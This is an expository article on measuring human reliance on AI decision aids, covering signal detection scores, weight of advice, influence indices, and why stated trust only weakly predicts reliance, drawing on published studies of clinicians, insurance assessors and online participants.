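People who decide to accept more advice, without looking at it any more closely, will raise their relative AI reliance and lower their relative self-reliance. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how well people pick out faint signals from noise, separates this general readiness to accept from the ability to tell good advice from bad. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it by treating correct advice as the signal. If H is the share of correct advice that a person accepts and F the share of wrong advice, then

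discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

bias: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the person accepts wrong advice as often as correct advice. A negative c means she leans towards accepting advice whatever its quality, and a positive c means she leans towards rejecting it.

Across all 20 claims, the assessor's final answer matched the AI's on 12 of the 14 where the AI was right and five of the six where it was wrong. Her d′ is therefore 1.07 − 0.97, or about 0.1, and her c is about −1. She apparently accepts nearly all the AI's advice and can hardly tell good from bad.

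But this calculation again includes the 12 claims where her first answer already matched the verdict. Those answers matched nine of the 14 correct verdicts and three of the six wrong ones, which gives a d′ of 0.37. This can't reflect an ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, because she hadn't seen any advice yet. The score was positive only because she has some skill at spotting fraud, and people who are good at a task tend to agree with correct advice more often than with wrong advice.

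Berger and colleagues avoid this problem by counting only initial disagreements. H is then 3/5 and F is 2/3, so the assessor's d′ is −0.18 and her c is −0.34. The negative d′ means that she followed wrong advice at a higher rate than correct advice, but eight claims are far too few to distinguish −0.18 from zero. If she had resisted one more piece of wrong advice, her d′ would have been 0.68.

Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. People disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. They kept their own answer in 80 per cent of the disagreements where the AI was wrong, but took its advice in only 34 per cent of those where it was right. Taken at face value, these two averages give a d′ of about 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, which means people resisted wrong advice mainly because they tended to resist the AI's advice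 whether it was right or wrong.

Measuring discrimination and bias separately can also show what would improve people's decisions. In one of the datasets, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine and were right 51 per cent of the time, while the AI was right 87 per cent. According to Berger and colleagues' model, these people could have become much more accurate just by accepting more advice. In another dataset, on whether book reviews were positive or negative, people and the AI were about equally accurate, at 88 and 84 per cent. Accepting more advice would not have helped there. To improve, people would have had to become much better at recognising when the AI was wrong.

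A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this distinction. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 with another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, so they were no better at catching errors. The paper warns against reading the higher score as a sign that participants were better at telling right advice from wrong.

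Readers also need to check what a reported d′ measures. *Interacting with fallible AI* uses it to measure how well people classified images, and compares it with and without advice. Correct advice raised d′ by about 1.5 and wrong advice lowered it by about 0.7. With ideal reliance, correct advice would raise d′ and wrong advice would not lower it. Telling some participants to stay sceptical slightly reduced the gain from correct advice and made no clear difference to the loss from wrong advice.

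### Advice in the form of a number

Many systems give a price, a probability or some other number, and people can move part of the way towards it. Researchers then use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the assessor first puts the cost of a repair at £2,000, the AI says £3,000 and she settles on £2,600, she has moved £600 of the £1,000 towards the AI's figure, so the weight is 0.6. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it. For yes/no questions on which she and the AI disagree, the weight can only be 0 or 1, and its average over such questions is the switch rate.

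The weight of advice is undefined when the AI's estimate equals the assessor's first estimate, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If her first estimate is £2,000, the AI's is £2,010 and she rounds hers up to £2,050, the weight is 5. The weight is negative if she moves away from the advice, so dropping from £2,000 to £1,500 after the AI suggested £3,000 gives −0.5. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) prints the formula with absolute values, which would turn this into +0.5, the same score as for someone who moved halfway towards the AI's estimate. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone compromised, or that half the staff copied the AI and half ignored it. Like the switch rate, the weight of advice does not show whether the advice should have been followed.

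### Three ways of counting appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis group the 22 experiments they reviewed under three views, which they call traditional, appropriateness and dominance. Ten experiments took the traditional view, which compares the final decision with the advice and ignores the person's first answer. Ten took the appropriateness view, which is Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Two took the dominance view, devised by Federico Cabitza and colleagues, which assesses whether the AI's influence on the person helped or did harm. The table applies all three views to the assessor's claims.

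| First answer, advice, final answer | Claims | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 9 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | 3 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong, right, wrong | 2 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
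| Right, wrong, right | 1 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, wrong, wrong | 2 | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | 3 | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |

On the traditional view, the assessor relied appropriately on 13 claims out of 20. For yes/no questions, this figure always equals her final accuracy, because following correct advice and rejecting wrong advice both give the right answer. On the appropriateness view, she responded well in four of the eight disagreements. A report could therefore put her appropriate reliance at 65 or 50 per cent. The terms are also confusing, because the dominance view uses "beneficial over-reliance" for giving up a wrong answer in favour of correct advice, which everyone else regards as what people should do.

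Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the 22 experiments. Thirteen measured over-reliance, but only eight measured under-reliance. An experimenter who measures only over-reliance may count it as a success when people become more suspicious of all advice, including advice they should take.

These experiments may also have limited relevance to professionals. Twenty of the 22 used novices, mostly members of the public or online workers, and seven used a simulated AI. In many, the task was unrelated to what participants knew. A novice may be sensible to accept advice about an unfamiliar problem, while an experienced professional can check the advice using her own methods. The formulas work equally well for both groups, but the typical values from these experiments may not apply to professionals.

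### Agreement without influence

Campagner and colleagues studied medical staff in four two-step experiments with over 15,000 decisions. They report 330 clinicians, although the groups they describe add up to 314. They define influence as the AI's capacity to change a person's mind or confidence in a decision, and measure its capacity to change minds with an influence index. The index is the AI's agreement with the final decision minus its agreement with the first decision, both corrected for chance.

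Suppose "yes" and "no" answers are about equally common, so that chance alone would produce agreement on half of the claims. The assessor's first answers matched the AI's on 60 per cent of claims, which is 0.2 of the way from chance to perfect agreement. Her final answers matched on 85 per cent, which is 0.7 of the way. Her influence index is therefore about 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5. The clinicians' results were lower.

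| Task | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Decisions changed to match the AI | Influence index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart traces (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

In the last two rows, final agreement was almost identical, but the orthopaedists who read the X-rays changed their decisions to match the AI about six times as often as the radiologists who read the MRI scans. A hospital that looked only at agreement would think that both groups were using the AI to the same extent. The radiologists were right 79 per cent of the time on their own, and the AI was right 80 per cent of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on about 67 per cent of the scans even if the radiologists never saw the AI's answers.

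The exact figures are less certain than the contrast between them. The X-ray result comes from seven people who each looked at 12 images. For the MRI scans, Campagner and colleagues also report the index separately for groups of radiologists. Every group has a value between 0.03 and 0.18, which is hard to reconcile with an overall value of zero, though even 0.18 would be modest.

Their measure of appropriate reliance includes cases where the person and the AI agree, which Schemmer and colleagues discard. A doctor responds well if she becomes more confident when she and the AI are both right, or less confident when they are both wrong. This is reasonable, since someone who stops worrying about a diagnosis because the AI shares it has in a sense relied on the AI. But it makes the score depend heavily on confidence ratings. With the same decisions, the assessor would score 4/20 if her confidence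 never changed and 16/20 if it always moved in the right direction.

This may treat experts unfairly. The MRI radiologists rated their confidence from 1 to 6, and one who was right and had already chosen 6 could not go higher, so the case would count against her. Campagner and colleagues then compare each score with what chance would produce, assuming that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall and never stays the same. The MRI group scored −0.59, far below chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did often reject correct advice, but part of that result could reflect confidence that stayed the same.

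### What goes wrong at work

An ordinary workplace log records the AI's advice and the final decision, but not the person's judgment before seeing the advice. From this, the insurer could calculate that the assessor agreed with the AI on 17 of 20 claims, but not that she had reached 12 of those answers by herself. The insurer could require staff to record a first judgment. This need not slow them down, as the radiologists in Fogliato and colleagues' two-step group took no longer than the others. But it seems to make people agree with the AI less, so the insurer would change the behaviour it wanted to measure.

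Fogliato and colleagues also used a method that needs no first judgment. Their AI flagged a finding when its own confidence reached 60 per cent. Findings just above and just below that line should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump in how often radiologists report them is probably due to the flag. The one-step group reported 48 per cent of findings just above the line and 20 per cent of those just below it. After allowing for the general upward trend, the researchers estimated that the flag raised reporting by 24 percentage points in this group and 11 in the two-step group. An employer whose system has a fixed threshold could do the same analysis with existing records. But the result is an average for cases near the threshold and does not show whether the flag changed any particular decision.

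Even with first judgments, informative cases are scarce when the assessor and the AI are both usually right. If an assessor is right on 90 per cent of claims and the AI on 95 per cent, and their errors are unrelated, then in 1,000 claims only the AI will be right on about 95 and only the assessor on about 45. Her relative self-reliance would be calculated from those 45 claims.

Over-reliance, under-reliance, relative reliance and d′ all require a known right answer, which many workplaces lack. For the dog X-rays, Fogliato and colleagues counted a finding as present if at least half of a panel of 10 to 13 radiologists had reported it. The panel's agreement was only 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult images. A radiologist who rejected the AI's advice and sided with a minority of the panel would count as under-reliant,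 even if the minority was right. In other jobs, the decision can prevent anyone from finding out the right answer. A bank that refuses a loan, for example, never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Some questions, such as which of two advertisements is more attractive, may have no single right answer. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have tested these measures mostly on classification tasks with fixed answers, and that the output of generative AI often has no fixed answer to be checked against. The switch rate, the weight of advice and the influence index can still be calculated without a right answer, but they cannot show whether the reliance was appropriate.

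Mandated use is a more basic problem, because all these measures treat the final decision as the person's own. The nurse who had to follow the sepsis alert could therefore be classed as over-reliant. A two-step study would make this mistake worse, because she would first answer "not sepsis" and then start the protocol, and her obedience would look like a change of mind. If she was right about the patient, her relative self-reliance for that case would be 0. The same would happen to advertising designers whose work must reach a required score.

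The researcher could instead ask the nurse for two final answers, one on what she believes and one on what she is going to do. That would separate her judgment from the rule she has to follow. But the first answer states her opinion, and she may hesitate to put that in a record her employer can read.

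## How well stated trust predicts reliance

If trust guides reliance without determining it, people who report more trust in a system should rely on it somewhat more. Researchers test this by asking people about their trust and recording their decisions. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Not All Trust is the Same* with 298 people recruited online, whom they asked to imagine working in a university's student support office.

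Each participant saw the records of the same 15 second-year students, including grades, family background and tuition debts, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. Participants also saw predictions presented as coming from an AI, which they could reject. These predictions were prepared in advance, and four were wrong. The researchers did not use a real model because even a simple one was right more than 95 per cent of the time, which would have given participants little reason to disagree with it.

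The experiment had four conditions. The one-step group of 152 people saw the prediction together with the record, while the two-step group of 146 decided alone before seeing the prediction. About half of each group also saw an explanation, which highlighted the three facts that best supported the prediction. Nobody learned how well they had done until the end. After the last student, everyone completed a shortened version of an existing questionnaire on trust in computers, with answers from 1 to 5.

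The average trust score was 3.22. People's decisions matched the AI's prediction 73 per cent of the time. When people in the two-step group initially disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 35 per cent of the time. The table shows how these three measures were related.

| Measures compared | People | Correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated trust and agreement rate | 298 | 0.25 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
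| Stated trust and switch rate | 146 | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.39 |
| Agreement rate and switch rate | 146 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.77 |

The 0.70 partly reflects overlap between the two measures, because every switch to the AI's answer also counts as an agreement with it. The two figures of 0.25 have no such overlap, since each compares a questionnaire measure with a measure based on decisions.

### What a correlation of 0.25 predicts

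Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that is associated with variation in the other. With a correlation of 0.25, stated trust was associated with about 6 per cent of the variation in how often people agreed with the AI.

The effect on individual decisions is small. About one person in six has a trust score of 3.85 or more, which is at least one standard deviation above the average. Someone who scores exactly 3.85 would be expected to agree with the AI about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for someone with an average score, a difference of half a decision in 15. For switching, the expected rate rises from 35 to 41 per cent. If we picked two participants at random and guessed that the one with more trust also agreed with the AI more often, we would be right about 58 per cent of the time, assuming both measures follow a bell curve, compared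 with 50 per cent by chance.

Even this modest link may not mean that trust made people rely on the AI. Participants answered the questionnaire after making their decisions, and Spillner and colleagues suggest that some may have reported high trust because the predictions had matched their own intuitions.

### Stronger and weaker links elsewhere

*Interacting with fallible AI*, the two-session image study, found a stronger link. Across 131 people, stated trust correlated at 0.37 with how often they accepted the advice and at 0.43 with how often they switched to it, which corresponds to about 14 and 18 per cent of the variation. People with more trust gained more from correct advice (0.38) but lost more from wrong advice (−0.39). These results suggest that people who state more trust are generally more ready to accept advice, but no better at choosing which advice to accept.

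The nearest thing to a meta-analysis is *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023), which collected 25 correlations between people's stated trust in automation and their use of it or agreement with it. Their average was lower, at 0.15, which means stated trust accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in use or agreement. *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), a published review on the same question, also reports that the average correlation across people was quite low.

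Individual correlations vary widely around the average, from −0.23 to 0.71. The 0.71 came from only six people, and the same study found a correlation of −0.16. Some of the other strong results are harder to dismiss because they came from larger samples. One study of 72 people found 0.45, two studies, of 23 and 26 people, both found 0.47, and a study with 120 people per comparison found 0.44 in one comparison, though only 0.27 and 0.17 in two others. At a correlation of 0.45, stated trust accounts for about 20 per cent of the variation in reliance, so it is a useful guide to behaviour in some circumstances.

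Patton cites a theory by Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir, who expect trust and reliance to be less closely related when people cannot judge how much the automation is helping them, and when they have less freedom to decide. Spillner and colleagues' participants could not judge how much it was helping because they received no feedback. A nurse who must follow every alert has less freedom to decide.

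Trust may also have more effect on how closely people check a system than on how often they accept its output. In the eye-movement studies that Patton found, people who trusted the automation more monitored it less, with an average correlation of −0.31. That average is based on only three correlations from two small groups of people.

Most of this evidence provides little information about professionals. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. In four five-minute trials, the aviators managed four simulated tasks at once and could hand any of them to an automated system. After each trial they rated Jian and colleagues' twelve statements. Their trust scores did not predict how long they left the automation on or whether they turned it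 on, either unprompted or when prompted. Workload was a better predictor, since they followed more prompts when they felt busier.

This study is too small to show that trust makes no difference to professionals. With 17 people, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily miss a link as strong as the one in *Interacting with fallible AI*. The aviators were also deciding whether to hand over a task, which is different from judging a piece of advice. They did not use the automation more when it was 90 per cent reliable than when it was 70 per cent, perhaps because five minutes was too short for them to notice the difference.

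### Trust and reliance as different things

The link may be weak because trust and reliance are different constructs. Spillner and colleagues conclude that they are, because researchers usually expect two measures of the same thing to correlate at 0.5 or 0.7 at least. But two poor measures of the same thing would also correlate weakly, so a low correlation alone doesn't show that the constructs differ. Cases where either trust or reliance changes without the other are better evidence.

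In their own experiment, for example, people in the two-step group accepted the AI's wrong predictions more often than people in the one-step group. The estimated effect would raise a 50 per cent chance of accepting a wrong prediction to about 61 per cent. Yet the two-step procedure had no general effect on stated trust. Trust was higher under the two-step procedure among people who saw explanations (3.34 against 3.09) and slightly lower among those who did not (3.20 against 3.25). A company that compared the two procedures by questionnaire alone would have missed the increase in over-reliance. That increase also conflicts with Fogliato and colleagues' finding that veterinary radiologists agreed with the AI less under a two-step procedure, so the effect of deciding first may depend on the task or on people's expertise.

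*Interacting with fallible AI* shows that trust and reliance can diverge over time. The advice was right about 90 per cent of the time at first, deteriorated in steps to 45 per cent, and then returned to 90. Participants rated their trust and distrust five times. Both ratings changed after the advice had become much worse, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. Participants' accuracy, measured as d′, fell from about 2.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 while the advice was poor, but then returned to 2.0. Their accuracy should have stayed lower if they had begun to ignore the advice, so they probably still relied on it.

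*Interacting with fallible AI* contradicts itself about how trust ratings changed after the advice got worse. Its abstract reports that trust rose and distrust fell, but its results and conclusion report the opposite, which the researchers had predicted. The published estimates fit the abstract if we read their signs in the usual way, although a fall in trust would be less surprising. Because of this contradiction, we can't tell from the study whether bad advice raises or lowers trust. Either way, people's stated trust had changed by the end, but their use of the advice apparently had not.

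Participants also rated how much they used the advice. Unlike their answers about trust, these ratings followed their behaviour and returned to their starting level. This suggests that the gap between stated trust and reliance does not arise simply because people describe themselves inaccurately.

Scharowski and colleagues (2022) also cite an experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people rated some decision aids as more trustworthy than others but were equally likely to rely on all of them. Self-confidence is another influence on reliance, and is especially relevant to experts. In one of Patton's experiments, a simulation of warehouse management, people used automation more when they had high trust in it and low confidence in themselves. Two radiologists could therefore trust an AI equally but rely on it very differently because one is more confident in her own reading of scans.

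### One rating and many decisions

The link between stated trust and reliance could also be weak because people give one overall judgment on a questionnaire but decide case by case whether to rely on a system. Raees and Papangelis describe trust as a broad impression for this reason. An insurance assessor who generally trusts an AI may still reject its verdict on a claim from a garage she knows to be dishonest. Averaging her decisions over many claims reduces the effect of such exceptions, but the average still depends on which claims she received.

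An overall rating also hides changes in trust during the task. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 75 people rated their trust in an aid from 0 to 100 after each of 40 memory tests, and learned each time whether their final answer was right. A correct recommendation raised trust by one or two points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about four or five. Trust fell more when people had given up a right answer to follow a wrong recommendation (5.0 points) than when they had rejected the recommendation (3.7). A single rating at the end records only their final level of trust, although they made most of their decisions at other levels.

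Asking about trust more often does not necessarily bring stated trust closer to behaviour, so timing may not be the main problem. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked 80 participants to rate their trust every ten trials. The participants judged whether 300 images contained more blue or more orange squares, first alone and then with an automated recommendation. The aid's accuracy rose from 50 to 100 per cent for half of them and fell from 100 to 50 per cent for the other half. Stated trust stayed flat in both groups, but participants tended to switch their answers more often as the aid improved and less often as it deteriorated. Neither trend was significant on its own, but the difference between them was.

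People may have responded to the aid's accuracy without changing their trust in it because the disagreements changed, though Holland and colleagues did not test this. When the aid is always right, it disagrees with people only when they have made a mistake, and they are probably less sure of those answers. When it is right half the time, it also disagrees with many correct answers that they were confident in. Someone who switched to the aid's answer whenever they were unsure, and never otherwise, would therefore switch more often as the aid improved, even if their trust in it stayed the same. Asking about the system more often would not reveal this, so researchers would have to ask about particular recommendations.

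### Measurement error

Random error in either measure also makes a correlation weaker. A participant may misread a statement about trust, or accept a prediction because she was tired. Researchers express the amount of such error as reliability, the share of the variation in a score that is not random. A reliability of 1 means no random error, and 0 means nothing else. The psychologist Charles Spearman showed in 1904 how to estimate what the correlation would be without the error:

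corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

Spillner and colleagues do not report reliabilities. If we assume 0.9 for the trust questionnaire and 0.5 for the measure of reliance, the calculation is

0.25 ÷ √(0.9 × 0.5) = 0.25 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 0.37

The corrected figure corresponds to about 14 per cent of the variation, up from 6 per cent. On these assumptions, measurement error obscures more than half of the shared variation, but the link is far from strong even after correction. With the same correction, the confidence interval for the agreement rate runs from about 0.21 to 0.52.

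An assumed reliability of 0.5 for decisions is plausible for switching, given the published figures. The agreement and switch rates imply that a typical person in the two-step group disagreed with the AI on about six of the 15 students. With only six chances to switch, people with the same tendency to switch would still have quite different switch rates by luck. A rough calculation suggests that luck accounts for nearly half of the variation that Spillner and colleagues observed, which gives a reliability of slightly over 0.5.

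For the agreement rate, the same method gives a reliability of only about 0.2, which would raise the corrected correlation to about 0.6. This is probably too high, because the calculation treats all 15 students as equally easy to judge. If some were easier than others, luck played a smaller part than the calculation implies. Still, the correction depends heavily on the reliability of the behavioural measure. This is easy to overlook because decisions seem more objective than questionnaire answers, but 15 decisions can be a poor estimate of how a person generally behaves.

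If measurement error is important, studies with more data per person should find stronger links between trust and reliance. *Interacting with fallible AI* fits this prediction. It found higher correlations, and each participant made 216 decisions with advice and the researchers averaged five trust ratings. But it also differed in its tasks, bonus payments and changes in the quality of the advice, so the higher correlations may have other causes. Even with 300 decisions and 31 trust ratings from each person, Holland and colleagues found that the ratings did not follow the changes in behaviour.

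The correction deals only with random error, so it makes no allowance for employees who consistently overstate their trust to please a manager.

Each explanation probably accounts for part of the gap between stated trust and reliance. Measurement error makes the link look weaker than it is, and overall ratings miss differences between cases. Neither easily explains why people rely more on an AI after a change in procedure that leaves their average trust about the same. Explaining that requires treating trust and reliance as different things.

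### What the weak link means for questionnaires

A trust questionnaire can measure attitude well even if it predicts behaviour badly. The nurse who had to follow the sepsis alert, for example, could have answered one accurately, but her answer would not have predicted what she did. To judge whether a questionnaire is valid, researchers need other evidence, such as whether scores fall when a system plainly fails.

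In *When To Seek Help* (2024), participants rated both their trust in an autonomous system and their reliance on it, and the reliance rating rose by about 0.63 points for each extra point of trust. This figure is a slope, so it isn't comparable with the correlation of 0.25. Even a strong link between the two ratings would not show that stated trust predicts what people do, because people may not act as they say, as McGrath and colleagues acknowledged about their own results.

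The link is too weak for employers to use trust scores to identify which employees rely on a system too much. Suppose a bank gives extra training to the quarter of its staff with the highest trust scores. With a correlation of 0.25, about 36 per cent of them would also be in the quarter who agree with the AI most, compared with 25 per cent if the bank had chosen people at random. Most of the staff who agree with the AI most would therefore miss the training, and even they would not necessarily be relying on it too much.

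Patton and Wickens also reviewed experiments that changed the reliability of automation, and found that higher reliability increased trust ratings twice as fast as it increased people's dependence on the automation. Trust and reliance can therefore rise together when a system improves, even though differences in trust between its users only weakly predict who relies on it most. If trust scores jump after an upgrade, an employer could reasonably expect reliance to rise too, but by less.

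## Why researchers avoid asking "do you trust it?"

Some researchers do not ask people whether they trust a system. Ogawa and colleagues, for example, asked advertising designers about their work with an AI score instead. There are six main reasons to avoid the question. Three are objections to the word "trust": people understand it differently, it is hard to translate, and it can suggest an opinion the worker did not have. An interviewer can largely avoid these problems by asking about something else. The other three apply to anything people say about themselves, including how they use a score: workers may protect themselves, people often don't know what influenced them, and asking may change what they do.

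### One word, several meanings

A loan officer who says she trusts a credit score may mean that it is usually right, that she feels safe acting on it, or that she respects the company that built it. If her colleague means something else by the word, researchers can't tell from their trust ratings which of them trusts the score more.

Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, examined whether people separate trust from related ideas. They showed 418 British adults an AI system's predictions about whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous. Participants rated each prediction on sliders from 0 to 100 for how much they trusted it, how trustworthy it was and how accurate they thought it was. In theory these ideas differ, since trust is an attitude towards the system, trustworthiness is a property of the system, and accuracy is only one part of trustworthiness.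 But ratings of trust and trustworthiness correlated at 0.93, trustworthiness and accuracy at 0.91, and trust and accuracy at 0.87. The three near-identical statements in McGrath and colleagues' short scale correlate with each other about as strongly. Ventura and colleagues doubt that even fluent English speakers can reliably tell the three ideas apart without guidance.

The experiment may exaggerate the overlap. Participants could win a bonus for estimating accuracy well, which gave them a reason to keep thinking about accuracy. They also had nothing to lose from a wrong prediction, because the lesions were other people's. If trust requires vulnerability, as Lee and See hold, then participants' trust was little more than an expectation that the system was right, which is almost the same as an estimate of its accuracy. A dermatologist who would be held responsible for a missed cancer might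 well give three different ratings.

People have drawn finer distinctions in conversation. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven practitioners who develop or manage AI systems and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, such as job applicants. Several practitioners distinguished trust from behaviour such as reliance and compliance. One said that users may follow a recommendation because they "have no other solutions". Four also distinguished trust from trustworthiness, which they associated with the system's features, the quality of the work behind it or the organisation responsible for it.

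Their training may have helped these practitioners separate trust from behaviour. Two of them had backgrounds in human-computer interaction and human factors, where the difference between trust and reliance is a standard topic. The interviewers also asked everyone to define both "Human-AI trust" and "Trustworthy AI", which encourages people to look for a difference. None of the examples comes from the seven people affected by decisions, and Vereschak and colleagues did not set out to interview users, who would include nurses and loan officers. Their findings are therefore compatible with the slider ratings. People who have thought about these ideas can separate them when asked for definitions, but members of the public may not do so when rating one prediction after another.

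Researchers can deal with much of this problem by explaining what they mean by "trust" or asking what the worker means. Vereschak and colleagues asked their interviewees directly for their definitions. So the ambiguity is a good reason not to ask "Do you trust it?" without explanation, but a weaker reason never to mention trust.

### Trust in other languages

The French word "confiance" can mean trust or confidence, which some English-language researchers treat as distinct. A common Japanese word for trust, "shinrai", is written with characters for believing and relying, so it combines the attitude and the behaviour that Lee and See separated. French and Japanese workers may therefore answer a slightly different question from their English-speaking colleagues, even if the translation is accurate.

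The usual safeguard is to have native speakers check the translation. Vereschak and colleagues wrote their questions in English, offered them in French and German, and asked native speakers to check their English translations of the answers. This can catch wrong or misleading words, but it cannot show whether people who trust a system equally would give it the same rating in each language. To find that out, researchers need to compare large groups of speakers of each language. Even a translation tested among native speakers, such as Cai and colleagues' Chinese scale, may produce scores that can't be compared with English ones.

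Translation could plausibly distort findings about AI decision support, but there is little direct evidence that it has. The problem matters most to researchers who compare countries. An employer that surveys only its Paris office just needs to know what "confiance" means to the staff there. Indirect questions need translating too, but "What did you do the last time the score was low?" contains no word as ambiguous as "trust".

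### Opinions formed on the spot

A researcher who asks "Do you trust the system?" assumes that the worker has an opinion about the system and that trust is a sensible way to describe that opinion. A designer may have used a score every day for a year and thought of it only as a delay to her work. If a researcher asks her to rate her trust from 1 to 7, she will probably choose a number, and it will look just like a rating based on a colleague's long-held opinion. Many questionnaires give her no alternative. Ventura and colleagues, for example, required an answer to every item to avoid missing data.

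In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark and colleagues (2021) showed participants a robot in a fire evacuation and let them mark statements from several trust questionnaires as not applicable to this robot, or to robots in general. Participants did so for several statements, including "This robot is principled". When the researchers presented a humanoid robot playing a game instead, the number of these responses changed, even for "not applicable to robots in general". Since what applies to robots in general should not depend on which robot someone has just seen, participants were probably working out their answers from the example they were shown.

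Overall trust scores changed little despite these responses, so some statements may suggest ideas to people without affecting the average much. The greater danger is that a researcher may read a high score as evidence that people think a robot has principles, when many of them consider the idea meaningless.

An opinion that someone has formed on the spot is likely to change if the researcher asks again later, but most researchers ask only once. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) reviews the 128 most cited articles on the subject, and 88 of them measured trust only once. Researchers also bring different ideas to the question. In 35 of the articles, they wrote their own items. Another 74 used standardised questionnaires. Of these, 17 used Jian and colleagues' scale, and the others drew on 51 different sources.

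Open questions let people reject the researcher's assumptions. When Vereschak and colleagues asked about trust in AI, many interviewees talked about trust in people, including the developers, other users and whoever had certified the system. A rating scale about "the system" would have missed this. But these interviewers did use the word "trust", so the benefit came from letting people answer in their own words. Indirect questions also contain assumptions. Asking "What do you do when the score contradicts you?" assumes that contradictions are important.

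### Answers that protect the worker

An employee may suspect that her answer will reach the manager who bought the system or the company that developed it. She may overstate her trust to avoid seeming resistant to change. She may also understate it, because admitting that she depends on the system could make her own expertise look unnecessary. Indirect surveys suggest that people under-report their use of AI. Because the bias can go either way, a researcher cannot correct for it by adding or subtracting a fixed amount.

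Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, measured how far people adjust their opinions to please an interviewer. They conducted 450 short interviews in Bangalore with male auto rickshaw drivers and male students at an elite scientific institute. In the first experiment, the interviewer played the same video on two identical phones, said that one phone used her new video player, and asked which looked better. Of 200 men, 103 preferred the interviewer's phone, 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. Drivers who spoke to a foreign interviewer through a translator showed the largest effect, preferring her phone by 35 to 7.

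In a second experiment, one video was visibly worse. The table shows how many men in each group of 50 preferred the worse video, depending on whether the interviewer had said that it used her player.

| Group | Interviewer | Said it was hers? | Preferred the worse video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | Either | No | 4 |
| Drivers | Local | Yes | 18 |
| Drivers | Foreign, with translator | Yes | 27 |
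| Students | Foreign | No | 1 |
| Students | Foreign | Yes | 10 |

More than half of the drivers who spoke to the foreign interviewer said they preferred a video when she claimed it as hers, though hardly anyone preferred it when she did not. Her status may have caused this, but so may the presence of two interviewers, because she always brought a translator to interviews with drivers.

It is hard to say how large this effect would be among professionals. Like the students, professionals often have a similar status to the researcher and know the subject well, which should make them more willing to criticise. But an employee may be worried about her job, whereas the men in Bangalore risked only a moment's awkwardness.

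The interviewers never mentioned trust, so avoiding the word does not remove the pressure to please. Asking about events may help more. Dell and colleagues cite research in Indonesian health centres, where patients tended to withhold criticism from the government workers who collected their opinions. The researchers suggested asking about events and behaviour instead. For example, a designer who would politely praise a score might still describe spending an afternoon redoing a layout to raise it.

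But a question about events can be more threatening than one about trust. The nurse who received the false sepsis alert could say she distrusted the system without admitting misconduct. If she had ignored an alert without the physician's approval, an honest answer to "What did you do next?" would reveal that she had broken a hospital rule. Indirect questions are therefore more useful with people who want to be polite than with people who fear punishment. The second group needs a good reason to believe their employer will not see their answers.

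### What people know about their own decisions

Even a worker who wants to be honest may not know how much a score influenced her. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), the classic statement of this problem, argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. When asked why they made a choice, they give a cause that seems plausible, much as an outsider would. They are right only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible.

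In their best-known experiment, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. From left to right, the pairs received 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices, according to a later paper quoted in *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, by Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani. When the researchers asked people why they had chosen a pair, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer".

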